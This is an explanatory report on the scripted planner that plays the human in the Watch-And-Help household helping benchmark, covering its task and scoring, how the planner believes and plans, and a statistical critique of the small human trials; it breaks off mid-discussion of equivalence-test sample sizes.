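# Scripted planners that play the human in household helping benchmarks

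## Why household helpers are tested with a simulated person

Household helping benchmarks are standard tests of how well an AI agent can help somebody with chores such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. They run in a simulated home with two characters. One is the helper, the AI agent being tested, and the other represents the person who wants the chore done. In most runs, a hand-built planning program controls this second character. The program starts with a goal, plans how to reach it and moves the character accordingly. This report calls such a program a planner partner.

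*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021, introduced a benchmark of this kind built on a household simulator called VirtualHome-Social. The planner that plays the human is called Alice, and the helper is called Bob. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reused the planner, the time limit and the main score for a sequel, Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper has to work out the goal while helping. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on that sequel, again mostly with a planner in the person's place.

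### The task

A Watch-And-Help task has two stages. In the Watch stage, Bob watches Alice do a chore once from start to finish and has to infer her goal. In the Help stage, the simulator puts both characters in a different apartment, where Alice pursues the same goal again. They act at the same time, each taking one action per step, such as opening a fridge, grabbing a plate or walking a metre. Bob has to help Alice reach her goal in as few steps as possible.

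The helper can't just copy Alice's actions from the demonstration, because it works in a different apartment. If Alice took two plates from a particular cabinet, the new kitchen may not have that cabinet, or it may be empty. Only the goal stays the same, so the benchmark needs an exact way to specify goals.

A goal predicate is a condition on where objects end up, and a goal is a set of these predicates with a count for each. Puig and colleagues give the example "ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1", which means two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Any two plates will do, and it doesn't matter who carries them or in what order they arrive, because the simulator checks only the final arrangement.

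Each goal has two to eight predicates, drawn from 30 kinds that cover five household activities: setting the table, putting groceries away, preparing a meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with a snack. Nearly all of the predicates concern objects that either character could move. The reading activity is a partial exception because Alice herself must hold a book and sit on the sofa, although Bob can still fetch the pudding.

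Each run of the Help stage is called an episode. It ends in success as soon as every condition in the goal holds, or in failure if 250 steps pass first.

The benchmark has 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. In the first test set, each goal comes from a single activity, as in training, but combines predicates in ways the training tasks never did. Goals in the second test set mix two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. Two of the simulator's seven apartments are reserved for the Help stage of the test tasks, so the helper has not seen them before. Bob receives Alice's true goal during training but only the demonstration during testing.

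Puig and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from one demonstration, how often each of the 30 predicates occurs in the goal. On the first test set, 85% of the conditions it predicted were in the goal (a precision of 0.85), and it found 96% of the conditions that were (a recall of 0.96). On the second test set, which has mixed goals, precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. A helper therefore often starts the Help stage with a partly wrong goal, and on the second test set a substantial part of the goal is usually missing.

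### Keeping score

The first thing to measure is the success rate, the share of episodes that end before the time limit. The main measure of help is speedup. Take the number of steps Alice needs alone, divide it by the number of steps needed with Bob, and subtract one:

speedup = (steps alone ÷ steps with help) − 1

Suppose Alice needs 100 steps alone, and she and Bob need 80 together. The speedup is 100/80 − 1 = 0.25, even though they save only 20% of the steps. A speedup of 0 means Bob made no difference, a speedup of 1 means the pair finished in half the steps, and a negative speedup means Alice would have finished in fewer steps without Bob.

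Speedup can mislead when a helper makes some tasks faster and causes others to fail. On the second test set, Alice alone finished 95.4% of the tasks. With the best helper that had to infer the goal, the success rate fell to 88.6%, though the average speedup was a respectable 0.21.

Puig and colleagues therefore add a cumulative reward, which combines success and speed in one number. Each step subtracts 0.004, and reaching the goal adds 1. An episode that succeeds after T steps scores 1 − 0.004T, and one that fails after all 250 steps scores −1. In the example above, Alice scores 0.60 when she finishes alone in 100 steps, and the pair scores 0.68 when they finish in 80.

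The reward penalizes failure heavily. Finishing a task on the last step scores 0, while failing scores −1. If a helper cuts 93 of every 100 tasks from 100 steps to 80, but gets in the way so badly in the other 7 that the pair never finishes, its average reward is 0.93 × 0.68 − 0.07 × 1, or about 0.56. Alice would have earned 0.60 alone, so by this measure the helper does harm, even though it shortens most tasks by a fifth.

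The speedup formula uses the number of steps Alice needs alone as its baseline, and Alice is a program. If her planner wastes steps by searching rooms in a poor order, a helper has more waste to remove and its speedup goes up. A helper's score therefore depends partly on how the planner was written.

### Three jobs for one planner

Alice has three jobs in this benchmark, and a program could do one well and another poorly.

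One job of the scripted planner is to produce demonstrations. According to the documentation for the code that Puig and colleagues released, a planner generated the episodes for the Watch stage. Besides the demonstrations for the training tasks, the team synthesised 5,303 more solely to train the network that infers goals. That network therefore learned how behaviour reveals a goal only from examples of the planner's behaviour.

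Alice is also the training partner. Some of the helpers in the benchmark learn by reinforcement learning, trying things out and adjusting towards whatever earns reward. The most successful of these, called Hybrid, has a learned part that chooses the next subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the table, and a conventional planner that works out the individual actions. The learned part first practises alone. It then trains further with Alice working alongside, and earns a reward whenever either of them satisfies a condition in the goal.

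Alice is the test partner. Puig and colleagues ran each test task five times with different random seeds, which makes 500 episodes for one helper on one test set. The simulator also lets a real person control Alice, and they ran small trials that way, but the benchmark's main results come from episodes in which both characters are programs.

### Why not use people?

Household helpers are tested with a simulated person mainly to save time. The largest training figure in the paper is 100,000 episodes. If a person at the keyboard took two seconds to choose each action, a full episode of 250 steps would last a little over eight minutes, and 100,000 of them would take nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The simulator runs ten actions a second in a single process, and Puig and colleagues trained with ten processes in parallel, so the same number of steps takes about three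 days.

However, those 100,000 episodes did not involve Alice. They trained a different learning helper in the basic skill of finding and grabbing an object, in an apartment with nobody else in it. The paper gives no episode count for the later round in which Hybrid worked beside Alice, so the figure shows only how much practice such learners need in general. Still, even a hundredth of that practice, 1,000 full episodes, would take about 140 hours of somebody's time, and the researchers would need those hours again for every new helper and every change to the training method.

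Testing takes less of people's time than training, but at two seconds an action, 500 episodes could still take up to 70 hours for each helper on each test set. People also learn the apartments, get used to the helper and get bored, whereas a program can start every episode fresh and face each new helper under the same conditions. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later simulator for people and robots in the home, lists safety, scale, cost and the trouble of setting up a standard procedure as general difficulties of training and testing with real people. Safety is a serious concern when the helper is a physical robot, but a minor one when the person is only clicking on a menu.

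The program that plays the person can be written by hand or trained to imitate people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recording people as they played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked and training programs to imitate them. *Watch-And-Help* rejected this approach, arguing that such imitators "would not reliably perform complex tasks in partially observable environments". In a partially observable environment, an agent sees only part of the world, here the objects in its own room that are not inside closed containers.

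The objection is plausible because an Overcooked player has six possible actions at each step, while a character in VirtualHome-Social has 167 on average and must also keep track of which cupboards it has already searched. Even in Overcooked, the imitators sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and Carroll and colleagues added a rule to get them unstuck. But the objection is still a prediction, since *Watch-And-Help*, by Puig and colleagues, reports no experiment in which an imitator attempted the household tasks. They instead built a program that estimates where unseen objects might be and makes a new plan at every step.

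### The argument for the substitute

A hand-written program can certainly do all three jobs cheaply. Whether it does them well enough to stand in for a person is a further claim, and Puig and colleagues do argue for it. They conclude from their trials that working with the planner is, in general, "comparable to collaboration with real humans", and that their procedure for training and evaluation is therefore "both scalable and comprehensive". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

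1. When the planner does a chore alone, it acts like a person with the same goal.
2. Helpers score about the same when they work with the planner as when they work with real people.
3. Therefore researchers can use the planner to train helpers and to test them on a large scale.

This substitution argument is modest, because the procedure it defends still ends with a check with real people on a smaller set of tasks. The words "in general" also allow for an exception that the team reports, in which a helper with a randomly chosen goal, often in conflict with Alice's, did better with people than with the planner.

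Premise 2 is the important one for testing. If the scores agree, it hardly matters whether the planner moves through a kitchen the way a person would. But a substitute is meant to score helpers that nobody has yet tried with people, and agreement on a few helpers doesn't settle whether the scores will agree for the next one. Premise 1 is supposed to fill that gap, because if the planner is like a person, there is some reason to expect the agreement to carry over. However, premise 1 describes Alice alone in an apartment, whereas in a test the helper is always there too. We can learn rather little from how somebody searches for a wine glass alone about what they do when another character walks off with it.

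Using the planner to train helpers is even harder to justify than using it to test them. A helper trained with the planner adapts to the planner's behavior, including its quirks, and can only learn to handle reactions that the planner has. Scores from finished helpers are evidence about training only if those helpers were trained with the planner. Puig and colleagues tested three kinds of helper with real people. Two of them choose their actions by planning and never trained with Alice, the planner, so only Hybrid provides direct evidence for the claim that a helper can learn from working with Alice and then work as well with a person.

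## How the planner sees, believes and plans

At every step of an episode, Alice's program checks what is visible from where Alice stands, updates its estimate of where everything else might be, and guesses one complete arrangement of the home. It then plans how to reach the goal in that arrangement, carries out the first action, and makes a new plan at the next step. Puig and colleagues describe this routine in an appendix to *Watch-And-Help*.

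Suppose Alice has to put a wine glass on the dinner table. She is standing in the kitchen and can't see a wine glass.

### What Alice can see

The simulator gives the planner a graph instead of camera images. Each object is a node with a name and a state, such as "cabinet" and "closed", and links between nodes record, for example, that an apple is in the cabinet or a plate is on the table. Each object also keeps the same number for the whole episode, so the planner can tell one plate from another.

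The graph covers only what Alice can see, so while she stands in the kitchen it includes a plate on the counter but not one in a closed cupboard or on the coffee table in the next room. But she never overlooks anything in view. When a cupboard door opens, everything inside appears in the graph at once, whereas a person might miss a glass at the back.

Alice can see into an open container whether she or the helper opened it. In the slides for their conference talk, Puig and colleagues show Alice looking for wine. The helper opens a cabinet with a bottle in it, and Alice walks over and takes the bottle. Even a helper that acts at random sometimes speeds up a task, mainly because it happens to open containers while Alice can see into them. But on average, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between Alice with the random helper and Alice alone.

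### What the program believes about the rest

The program starts with a list of the objects in the home but not their locations. For each object it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the places where that object could be. Before Alice has seen anything, each of these places has the same probability.

The list already gives Alice's program a considerable advantage, because the program starts with the information that the glass exists and only has to find it. A guest in a strange kitchen may not know whether the hosts own any wine glasses, and may sensibly give up after a few cupboards.

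Suppose the glass is equally likely to be in any of five places: the kitchen cabinet, the fridge, the dishwasher, the living-room cabinet or on the living-room coffee table. Each place has a probability of 0.20. Alice opens the kitchen cabinet and finds it empty, so its probability falls to 0. The other four places remain equally likely, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so each rises from 0.20 to 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

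This is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence. The calculation is simple here because there are only three kinds of observation. The glass comes into view and its place gets a probability of 1, a place is ruled out completely, or the program learns nothing about that place. In the code that Puig and colleagues released, the agents also plan from a belief that changes with each new observation.

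### One guess at a time

Both search methods that produce Alice's plan require a definite location for every object, but a belief can leave several locations possible. The program couldn't go through every arrangement one by one, because ten unseen objects with five possible places each would have 5¹⁰ arrangements, or nearly ten million.

For each unseen object, the program picks one place at random, using the probabilities in the belief. This produces a sampled world, a complete arrangement of the home that fits everything Alice has seen so far. The program then plans as if this arrangement were the real one.

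What happens when Alice finds the kitchen cabinet empty depends on where the glass was in the sampled world.

If the program had guessed that the glass was in the kitchen cabinet, that guess was wrong. The program then draws a new place from the updated belief, which gives each of the four remaining places a one-in-four chance. If it draws the fridge, Alice goes there next.

If the program had instead guessed that the glass was in the living-room cabinet, its guess would not change when Alice saw that the glass was missing from the kitchen cabinet. She might have opened that cabinet to look for a plate, or Bob might have opened it while she was in the room. Her belief would still change as before, to 0.25 for each remaining place, but her plan for the glass would stay the same.

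The program redraws an object's place only when an observation has contradicted it. Puig and colleagues adopt this rule to keep the sampled world consistent from one step to the next. If the program instead drew a new place at every step from four equally likely ones, Alice would rarely keep the same target long enough to reach it. With the living-room cabinet six steps away, the chance of drawing it again at each of the next five steps would be (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, and Alice would spend much of the episode turning back and forth in the doorway.

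Holding on to old guesses makes Alice steadier without distorting the odds. After Alice finds the cabinet empty, for example, the program could be assuming the fridge for either of two reasons. It may have drawn the fridge at the start, with probability 0.20, or it may have drawn the cabinet, also with probability 0.20, and then switched to the fridge, with probability 0.25. The total probability is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.25, which matches the belief.

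### Choosing an order for the subgoals

To decide what to do first, the program turns the goal into subgoals that name particular objects in the sampled world. Suppose the goal is to put two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. In an example from Puig and colleagues, the sampled world has plates 12 and 52 and dinner table 31, so the subgoals are to put plate 12 on table 31 and plate 52 on table 31, plus one for the wine glass. The program includes only subgoals that the home doesn't yet meet and that Alice could achieve in the sampled world.

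Three subgoals can be done in six orders, and eight in 40,320. When there are spare plates, the program must also pick which ones to use. The order affects how far Alice has to walk, because one order may take her into the living room once and another twice.

The program chooses an order by Monte Carlo tree search, a method for problems with too many possible sequences of choices to check them all. It simulates many sequences, partly at random, and tries more of those whose opening choices have gone well so far. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) traces much of the interest in the method to its success at computer Go.

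The "tree" is a record of the sequences that the search has tried. Its root is the present situation, each branch from the root is a possible first subgoal, each branch from there a possible second one, and so on. Maloof, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a set of lecture slides, divides every trial into four stages:

1. Selection: start at the root and follow the most promising branches, until you come to a point from which the search hasn't yet tried every choice.
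2. Expansion: add one of the untried choices to the tree.
3. Simulation: continue from there with random choices until the end, and see how well the whole sequence does. This random continuation is also called a rollout.
4. Backpropagation: go back along the path and update the average result of every choice on it.

The averages mean very little after one trial, but after a few hundred, a first subgoal that tends to lead to short plans will have a better average than one that makes Alice go back and forth.

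Which branch counts as "most promising" takes some care. A search that always followed the branch with the best average so far could get stuck on a decent option because the best one had an unlucky first trial. The usual remedy is to add a bonus for choices that the search has rarely tried. In the form that Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, give, the search picks the choice with the highest value of

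average result + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of trials that have reached this point in the tree, n is the number of those that went on to make the choice in question, and c is a constant, the exploration coefficient.

Suppose the search has run 20 trials, scoring each between 0 and 1, with higher scores for shorter plans. Twelve trials began with plate 12 and averaged 0.70, five began with plate 52 and averaged 0.50, and three began with the glass and averaged 0.65. With c = 0.2, the totals including the bonus are 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 for plate 12, about 0.65 for plate 52, and 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85 for the glass. The next trial therefore begins with the glass, even though plate 12 has the higher average. With c = 0 there would be no bonus, and the search would try plate 12 again.

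### Working backward to an action

A subgoal such as "glass on table" is not yet something that Alice can do. The program still has to find the individual actions, and it does this by regression planning, which starts from the desired result and works backward. Suppose the glass is in the living-room cabinet in the sampled world. The reasoning then runs like this:

1. To get the glass onto the table, Alice has to put it there, so she must be next to the table with the glass in her hand.
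2. To be next to the table with the glass, she has to walk there after picking it up.
3. To pick it up, she has to grab it from the cabinet, so the cabinet must be open and within reach.
4. To have the cabinet open, she has to open it, so she must be standing next to it.
5. To stand next to it, she has to walk towards it, and she can do that now.

The search stops at the first action Alice can currently take. Reversing the chain gives a plan: walk, open, grab, walk, put.

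Searching forward would take far more computation. With 167 possible actions per step, there are about 130 billion sequences of five actions, and almost none of them help with the glass. Regression planning searches only actions that bring about a condition the plan needs, and for most household conditions there are very few.

Alice now carries out only the first action, and the program plans again after each step. If the cabinet is six metres away, walking there takes six steps, and the program makes six plans on the way, most of them nearly identical. A plan takes 0.05 seconds on average, so an episode that runs to the limit of 250 steps needs about 12.5 seconds of planning. Frequent replanning lets Alice respond when Bob changes something. If he puts a glass on the table in front of her, the condition for that subgoal is met, so the program removes it from the list and next makes a plan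 for the plates.

### The rule for closing containers

A planner designed only to finish quickly will leave containers open, because closing one takes a step and brings the goal no nearer. People usually close them, so Puig and colleagues added a rule that Alice closes a container when she finds nothing in it that the goal requires, or when she has finished moving the objects she needed into or out of it.

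The designers report that the rule brings her behaviour closer to what a real person would do in a home. This seems likely, though they give no measurement for it. They wrote the rule by hand after noticing something that people do, so this human likeness doesn't come from the belief or either search method. Any other domestic habit unrelated to the goal would need its own rule, and the appendix describes only this one.

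The rule also adds steps. If Alice looks into four empty cupboards before she finds the glass, she takes four extra steps to close them. These steps lengthen the baseline used to measure every helper's speedup.

In the paper, a closed door is never part of a goal, but the conference slides by Puig and colleagues show a plan for loading the dishwasher with three subgoals: glass in the dishwasher, cup in the dishwasher, and dishwasher closed.

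### A guess that the planner treats as a fact

The routine is weakest where it samples a single world from the belief. The belief records five possible places for the glass, but the search methods receive only one sampled world, in which the glass is, say, in the living-room cabinet. They then look for a good plan in that world.

The program assumes it knows where everything is, so its plans never include a step just to look for something. If it assumes the glass is somewhere other than the fridge, opening the fridge to check would be a wasted step. Alice therefore never searches in the strict sense. She goes to fetch the glass from its assumed location, and if it isn't there, she sets off to fetch it from somewhere else. This looks like a search from the outside, but she often checks places in a poor order.

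How poor the result is depends on the distances. Suppose only two places remain, both equally likely: the fridge, right beside Alice, and the living-room cabinet, ten metres away. Leaving out the steps for closing doors, if she tries the fridge first, she finds the glass after 1 step half of the time. Otherwise she needs 12 steps: 1 for the fridge, 10 to walk and 1 to open the cabinet. The average is 6.5 steps. If she tries the cabinet first, she finds the glass after either 11 or 22 steps, an average of 16.5.

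Half of the time, Alice's program samples a world in which the glass is in the living room, and she walks away from the fridge without opening it. She takes 11.5 steps on average, almost twice as many as she would if she checked the fridge first.

More computing time would not help, because every trial of the tree search takes place in the same sampled world. Extra trials only make the search more reliable at finding the best way to fetch a glass from a cabinet that may not contain one.

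Some planners, such as the one Silver and Veness introduced, avoid this problem. Their method also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it draws a new starting world from the belief for every trial. In half of the trials the glass would be in the fridge, and in the other half it would be in the living room. The tree branches on each action and on what the agent would see after it, so it can represent a plan such as "open the fridge, take the glass if it is there, and otherwise go to the living room". Opening the fridge now has a value, because what Alice sees there changes what she should do next. Silver and Veness prove that, if the belief is correct, their method approaches the best possible plan as the number of trials grows.

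That guarantee applies in the long run, and the method needs many simulations to cover many possible worlds. Silver and Veness report hundreds of thousands of simulations per second on problems such as the game of Battleship. A planner that has 0.05 seconds per step and must simulate a whole apartment would run far fewer. The single guess is a reasonable shortcut for a program that has to run thousands of episodes.

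It is also a reasonable model of a person, up to a point. People do act on hunches, and someone who is convinced that the glass is in the living room may well walk straight past the fridge. But the program heads for a location in the same way even when it assigns it no higher probability than the others.

### Where people keep their glasses

The uniform starting belief would be a problem even if the program planned perfectly. Alice's program initially treats a wine glass as equally likely to be in the fridge or the kitchen cabinet. People know that the cabinet is more likely, and in their own home they often remember where they put the glass.

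The table compares the planner's belief with one a person might have. The person's figures are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Place | Planner at the start | Planner after finding the kitchen cabinet empty | Person at the start | Person after finding the kitchen cabinet empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen cabinet | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
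| Living-room cabinet | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Coffee table | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Fridge | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

If the glass turns up in these places as often as the person expects, the person, who searches from the most likely place to the least likely, will look in 1.85 places on average before finding it. Alice, who searches in random order, will look in 3. Both learn from the empty cabinet in the same way, by ruling it out and scaling up the probabilities of the other places, so the person's advantage comes from starting with better information.

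How much this matters in the benchmark depends on where the simulator puts the glasses. If it scattered them evenly over all five places, any order of search would take 3 places on average, and the person's knowledge would not help. Puig and colleagues chart how often each kind of object starts in each location, so they could have given the planner those frequencies as its starting belief. That would have made Alice more efficient but not necessarily more human, since she would have known where the simulator puts things rather than where people keep them.

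Uniform beliefs suit a first-time visitor to a home, so they are an odd choice for the person who is supposed to live there. They do have one practical merit, which is that nobody has to decide what people know. Viewers who watched recordings of Alice noticed that she sometimes searched in a strange order.

In the sequel, Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues made the whole state of the home visible to both characters and left partial observability for later work. Alice knows from the start where every glass is and has nothing to search for, so the sequel's results don't test how the planner searches.

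### Bounded rationality

Puig and colleagues describe the planner as having bounded rationality, meaning that its plans are reasonably efficient but not optimal, because its search is limited. It tries a limited number of orders for the subgoals, and because it splits the problem into subgoals and actions, it can miss plans that would serve two subgoals at once.

Three settings of the tree search control how good the plans are. More simulations let the search compare the possible orders more reliably. Longer rollouts cover more future steps, which can show that a convenient first move leads to a long walk later. The exploration coefficient sets how the search divides its simulations between options that look good and those it has hardly tried. The paper's description of the planner names these settings but doesn't give their values. In the sequel, Puig and colleagues likewise treat the number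 of simulations and the length of the rollouts as ways to adjust an agent's "level of rationality".

This is a reasonable use of the term, since people can't think through 40,320 orders of doing the dishes either. But people fall short of the ideal in other ways too, and limited search may not be the most important one in a kitchen.

People forget, follow habits and get distracted, and Alice's program does none of these. It keeps a probability for every object in every place and never loses one, whereas a person who has searched six cupboards may lose track and open the second one again. People may also reach for the cupboard where they used to keep the glasses, or lay the forks before the plates because they always do. The program chooses an order by its estimated cost, plus some chance, and carries no preferences from one evening to the next. Its every action is part of a plan for the goal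 or an application of the closing rule, while a person may be distracted by a ringing phone, or open the fridge for the juice and come away with a piece of cheese.

Reducing the number of simulations won't produce any of this, because Alice will choose a worse order for her subgoals but still remember the contents of every cupboard. The difference matters to a helper because each problem calls for different help. If someone plans a poor route, the best help is to fetch the distant objects. Someone who has forgotten the pudding needs a reminder, and someone who has wandered off to answer the phone may need the helper to carry on alone.

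The label can also obscure why Alice is inefficient. She walks past the fridge on her way to the living room because she is planning in a sampled world, which is a guess. Even an unlimited search of that world would send her the same way, and none of the three settings affects the guess.

### What the design leaves out

In the published design, no part of the program represents the helper as having plans of its own. Alice's belief is about objects and her plans consist of her own actions, so everything described so far would work equally well if she lived alone.

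Suppose one plate is already on the table and Bob is walking towards it with the second. A person would leave the plates to Bob and turn to the glass. But Alice's program keeps the second plate on her list of subgoals until two plates are actually on the table, so she may go and fetch one herself. Her program doesn't account for what Bob is about to do, whereas the benchmark's planning helper, when it is given the true goal, leaves Alice the subgoal it predicts she will pursue next.

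The gap also affects what she believes about objects. Puig and colleagues show an episode in which Alice has seen an apple in a cabinet, Bob takes it while she is elsewhere, and Alice goes back to the cabinet for it. A person who hadn't seen Bob take the apple would make the same mistake, but a person who knew that somebody was helping with the groceries might suspect that it had moved. The program can't account for that possibility, because it updates Alice's beliefs only when she sees something new.

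Alice had seen the apple in the cabinet, so its probability was 1 there and 0 everywhere else. When she finds the cabinet empty, Bayes' rule can't update these probabilities, because she has just ruled out the only place with any probability. The rule assumes that objects stay where they are, but Bob can move them. The program needs some way to make the other places possible again, including cupboards that Alice found empty earlier, because Bob may have put the apple in one of them. The appendix explains that the program draws a new place when an observation contradicts the old one, but not how it rebuilds the probabilities in a case like this.

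The program also has no belief about what the helper is trying to do. If Bob carries a wine glass to the dishwasher, a person will conclude that he has misunderstood the task, or at least that he will do the same with the next glass. The program records only that the glass has moved. At the next step it plans to get the glass back, without allowing for the chance that Bob will interfere again.

Finally, Alice can't speak, so she can't ask Bob where the glasses are or tell him to leave the forks to her. The simulator would allow this, since an agent's observations can include messages from other agents, but Puig and colleagues list direct communication as future work.

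Later researchers have built agents with some of these missing parts. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) introduced CoBel-World, in which language-model agents keep beliefs about their partner's intentions as well as about the world. They use these beliefs to notice when their plans are likely to conflict, and send a message when it seems worthwhile. On two benchmarks, one of them a version of Watch-And-Help with communication, the system completed tasks 4 to 28% more efficiently than the strongest alternative and reduced communication by 64 to 79%. The teams consisted only of programs, so these results don't measure how much a human partner would gain, but they suggest that modeling one's partner is useful even for chores this simple.

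## What the Watch-And-Help trials with real people showed

Puig and colleagues compared Alice, the planner, with real people in three small studies. The first two test premise 1 of the substitution argument, that the planner acts like a person when it does a chore alone. In the first, people did chores in the simulator without a helper, and in the second, viewers rated recordings of people and of the planner. The third tests premise 2, that helpers score about the same with the planner as with people, by putting people in Alice's place beside a helper.

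The team found a statistically significant difference in only one of five comparisons. But people seem to have done slightly better in all five, and the studies were too small to show whether the differences are negligible.

All three studies used the same 30 test tasks, six drawn at random from each of the five household activities.

### Chores without a helper

In the first study, six people controlled Alice through a web page. Two people did each task, for a total of 60 runs. Puig and colleagues averaged the two step counts for each task and compared these averages with the planner's step counts on the same tasks.

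People needed slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference across the 30 tasks by its standard error (an estimate of how much that average would vary from one sample of tasks to another), gave t = −1.63. If people and the planner were equally efficient, a value at least that far from zero would turn up about 11% of the time (p = .11), above the conventional 5% cutoff for significance.

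Step counts are weak evidence of whether two characters behave alike. A person and Alice might both take 80 steps, the person because they walked to the wrong room once and Alice because she closes every cupboard she has searched. Solo step counts still matter for scoring, because a planner that is slower than a person inflates every helper's speedup.

The test also treats the 30 tasks as its sample, although only six people took part. It accounts for variation between tasks but not between people, and one or two unusually quick players could have shifted the average.

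### Ratings of the recordings

For the second study, the team recruited eight more people and showed each one 15 video replays. Every task had two videos, one with a person controlling the character and one with the planner controlling it. Viewers knew the goal and rated how strongly they agreed that the character "behaves similarly to a human given the same goal in this apartment", from 1 (strongly disagree) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (strongly agree). The team told them to judge the actions and ignore how the body moved, since both kinds of video used the same animated figures.

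The planner's videos averaged 3.38 and the people's videos 3.72, a difference that was not significant (t = −1.35, p = .19). Puig and colleagues concluded that the planner "can produce plans that are similar to real humans' plans".

The real people scored surprisingly low themselves. Viewers rated their videos, on average, only 0.72 points above neutral, a little less than halfway from neutral to strong agreement. Perhaps it is hard to recognise human behaviour in somebody who walks a metre at a time and picks actions from a menu. The low score leaves little room for the planner to fall behind. The planner scored 0.38 points above neutral, about half as much.

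Viewers said that people sometimes looked slightly more efficient than the planner because they didn't look for objects in unlikely places and avoided going back and forth between rooms. The planner behaved similarly most of the time, but occasionally searched the rooms in a counterintuitive order. Puig and colleagues attribute this to the planner's bounded rationality and the random sampling in its plans.

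These comments fit Alice's design. She searches unlikely places because she starts with a uniform belief, and she can leave a room before she has finished searching it because she plans around a single guess. Someone who knew the program would have predicted both complaints before anyone watched a video, which is a reason to think the gap in the ratings is real, even though the test alone couldn't establish it.

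### Working with a helper

The third study was a human-in-the-loop trial, in which a real person controls the human character while a helper works alongside. Twelve people did 90 trials, seven or eight each, so that each task came up once with each of three helpers:

- The planning helper, which the paper calls HP, infers the goal from a demonstration and then plans in much the same way as Alice.
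- Hybrid, the only one of the three that trained with Alice, also infers the goal.
- The random-goal helper plans as competently as HP, but for a goal chosen at random. The team gave it the same random goals with people as with the planner, so it was equally misguided in both conditions.

Puig and colleagues compared the cumulative reward each helper earned with people and with the planner. The difference was not significant for HP (t = −1.78, p = .1) or Hybrid (t = −0.5, p = .62), but it was significant for the random-goal helper (t = −2.36, p = .03). People finished more tasks with that helper than the planner did because they noticed that their goals conflicted and worked on other parts of their own goal first, which the planner couldn't do.

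The paper states that people did better with the random-goal helper, but it doesn't give the direction of the difference for the other two, HP and Hybrid. All three t values are negative. If the team subtracted in the same order each time, as one would expect of three tests reported together, people also scored higher with those two.

That doesn't mean the helpers were more useful to people. The reward measures how quickly the pair finishes, so a person who is quick alone will raise it with any helper. Suppose the planner needs 100 steps alone, a person needs 90, and each needs 80 with help. The reward is 0.68 in both cases, but the speedup is 0.25 for the planner and half that, 0.125, for the person.

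Speedup corrects for this, and the team found no significant difference there either. But the speedup for people compares the steps that six people took alone in the first study with the steps that 12 people took with help in this one. If the second group needed 10% fewer steps because they were better with the controls, a useless helper would appear to have a speedup of 0.11.

Failures also add a lot of noise. If one of the 30 tasks fails instead of succeeding in 100 steps, the average reward drops by about 0.05, the same as if all 30 tasks had taken 13 more steps.

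After each trial, people rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it to do its job. According to Puig and colleagues, these ratings were consistent with the objective scores. This suggests that the benchmark's scoring rewards helpers that people like working with. The ratings are not evidence that the scripted planner resembles people, because the planner doesn't rate the helper and so there is nothing to compare them with.

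### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

A difference can fail to reach significance because it is tiny or because the study is too small to detect it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing these two cases as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) estimates that around half of research papers make this mistake.

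Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference is a particular problem when researchers hope to find none, because small studies then favour them. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two non-significant results count as a successful replication, small enough samples can virtually always produce one. The same problem applies when comparing a planner with people. With three tasks instead of 30, hardly any difference would have been significant, so the planner would have seemed to match people almost regardless of how it performed.

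A confidence interval shows how much the data leave open. For the ratings, the paper gives enough information to work one out. The gap between the averages is 3.72 − 3.38 = 0.34 points. Since t is the gap divided by its standard error, the standard error is 0.34 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.25. With 30 pairs, a 95% interval extends about 2.05 standard errors either way:

0.34 ± 2.05 × 0.25, or roughly −0.2 to 0.9 points

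This interval runs from the planner seeming slightly more human than the people do to it scoring almost a full point lower than them on a five-point scale, which would put it below neutral. The study can't show which end is closer to the truth. Even if the true gap were the 0.34 points observed, a study of this size would yield a significant result only about one time in four.

The team needed an equivalence test, which shows whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the margin and one against the hypothesis that it lies below minus the margin. If they can reject both hypotheses, they conclude that the difference is small enough to ignore. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to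 checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

The 90% interval for the ratings runs from about −0.1 to 0.77 points, so the planner would count as equivalent to a person only if the margin were larger than 0.77. A margin that wide is too wide to be useful, because the people's videos scored only 0.72 above neutral and a planner with a perfectly neutral rating would still count as equivalent. With any smaller margin, the result is what Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls "undetermined", meaning neither significantly different nor demonstrably equivalent.

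How large would the study have to be? Lakens gives a formula for paired data. If the true gap is zero and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the number of pairs they need is about

8.6 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

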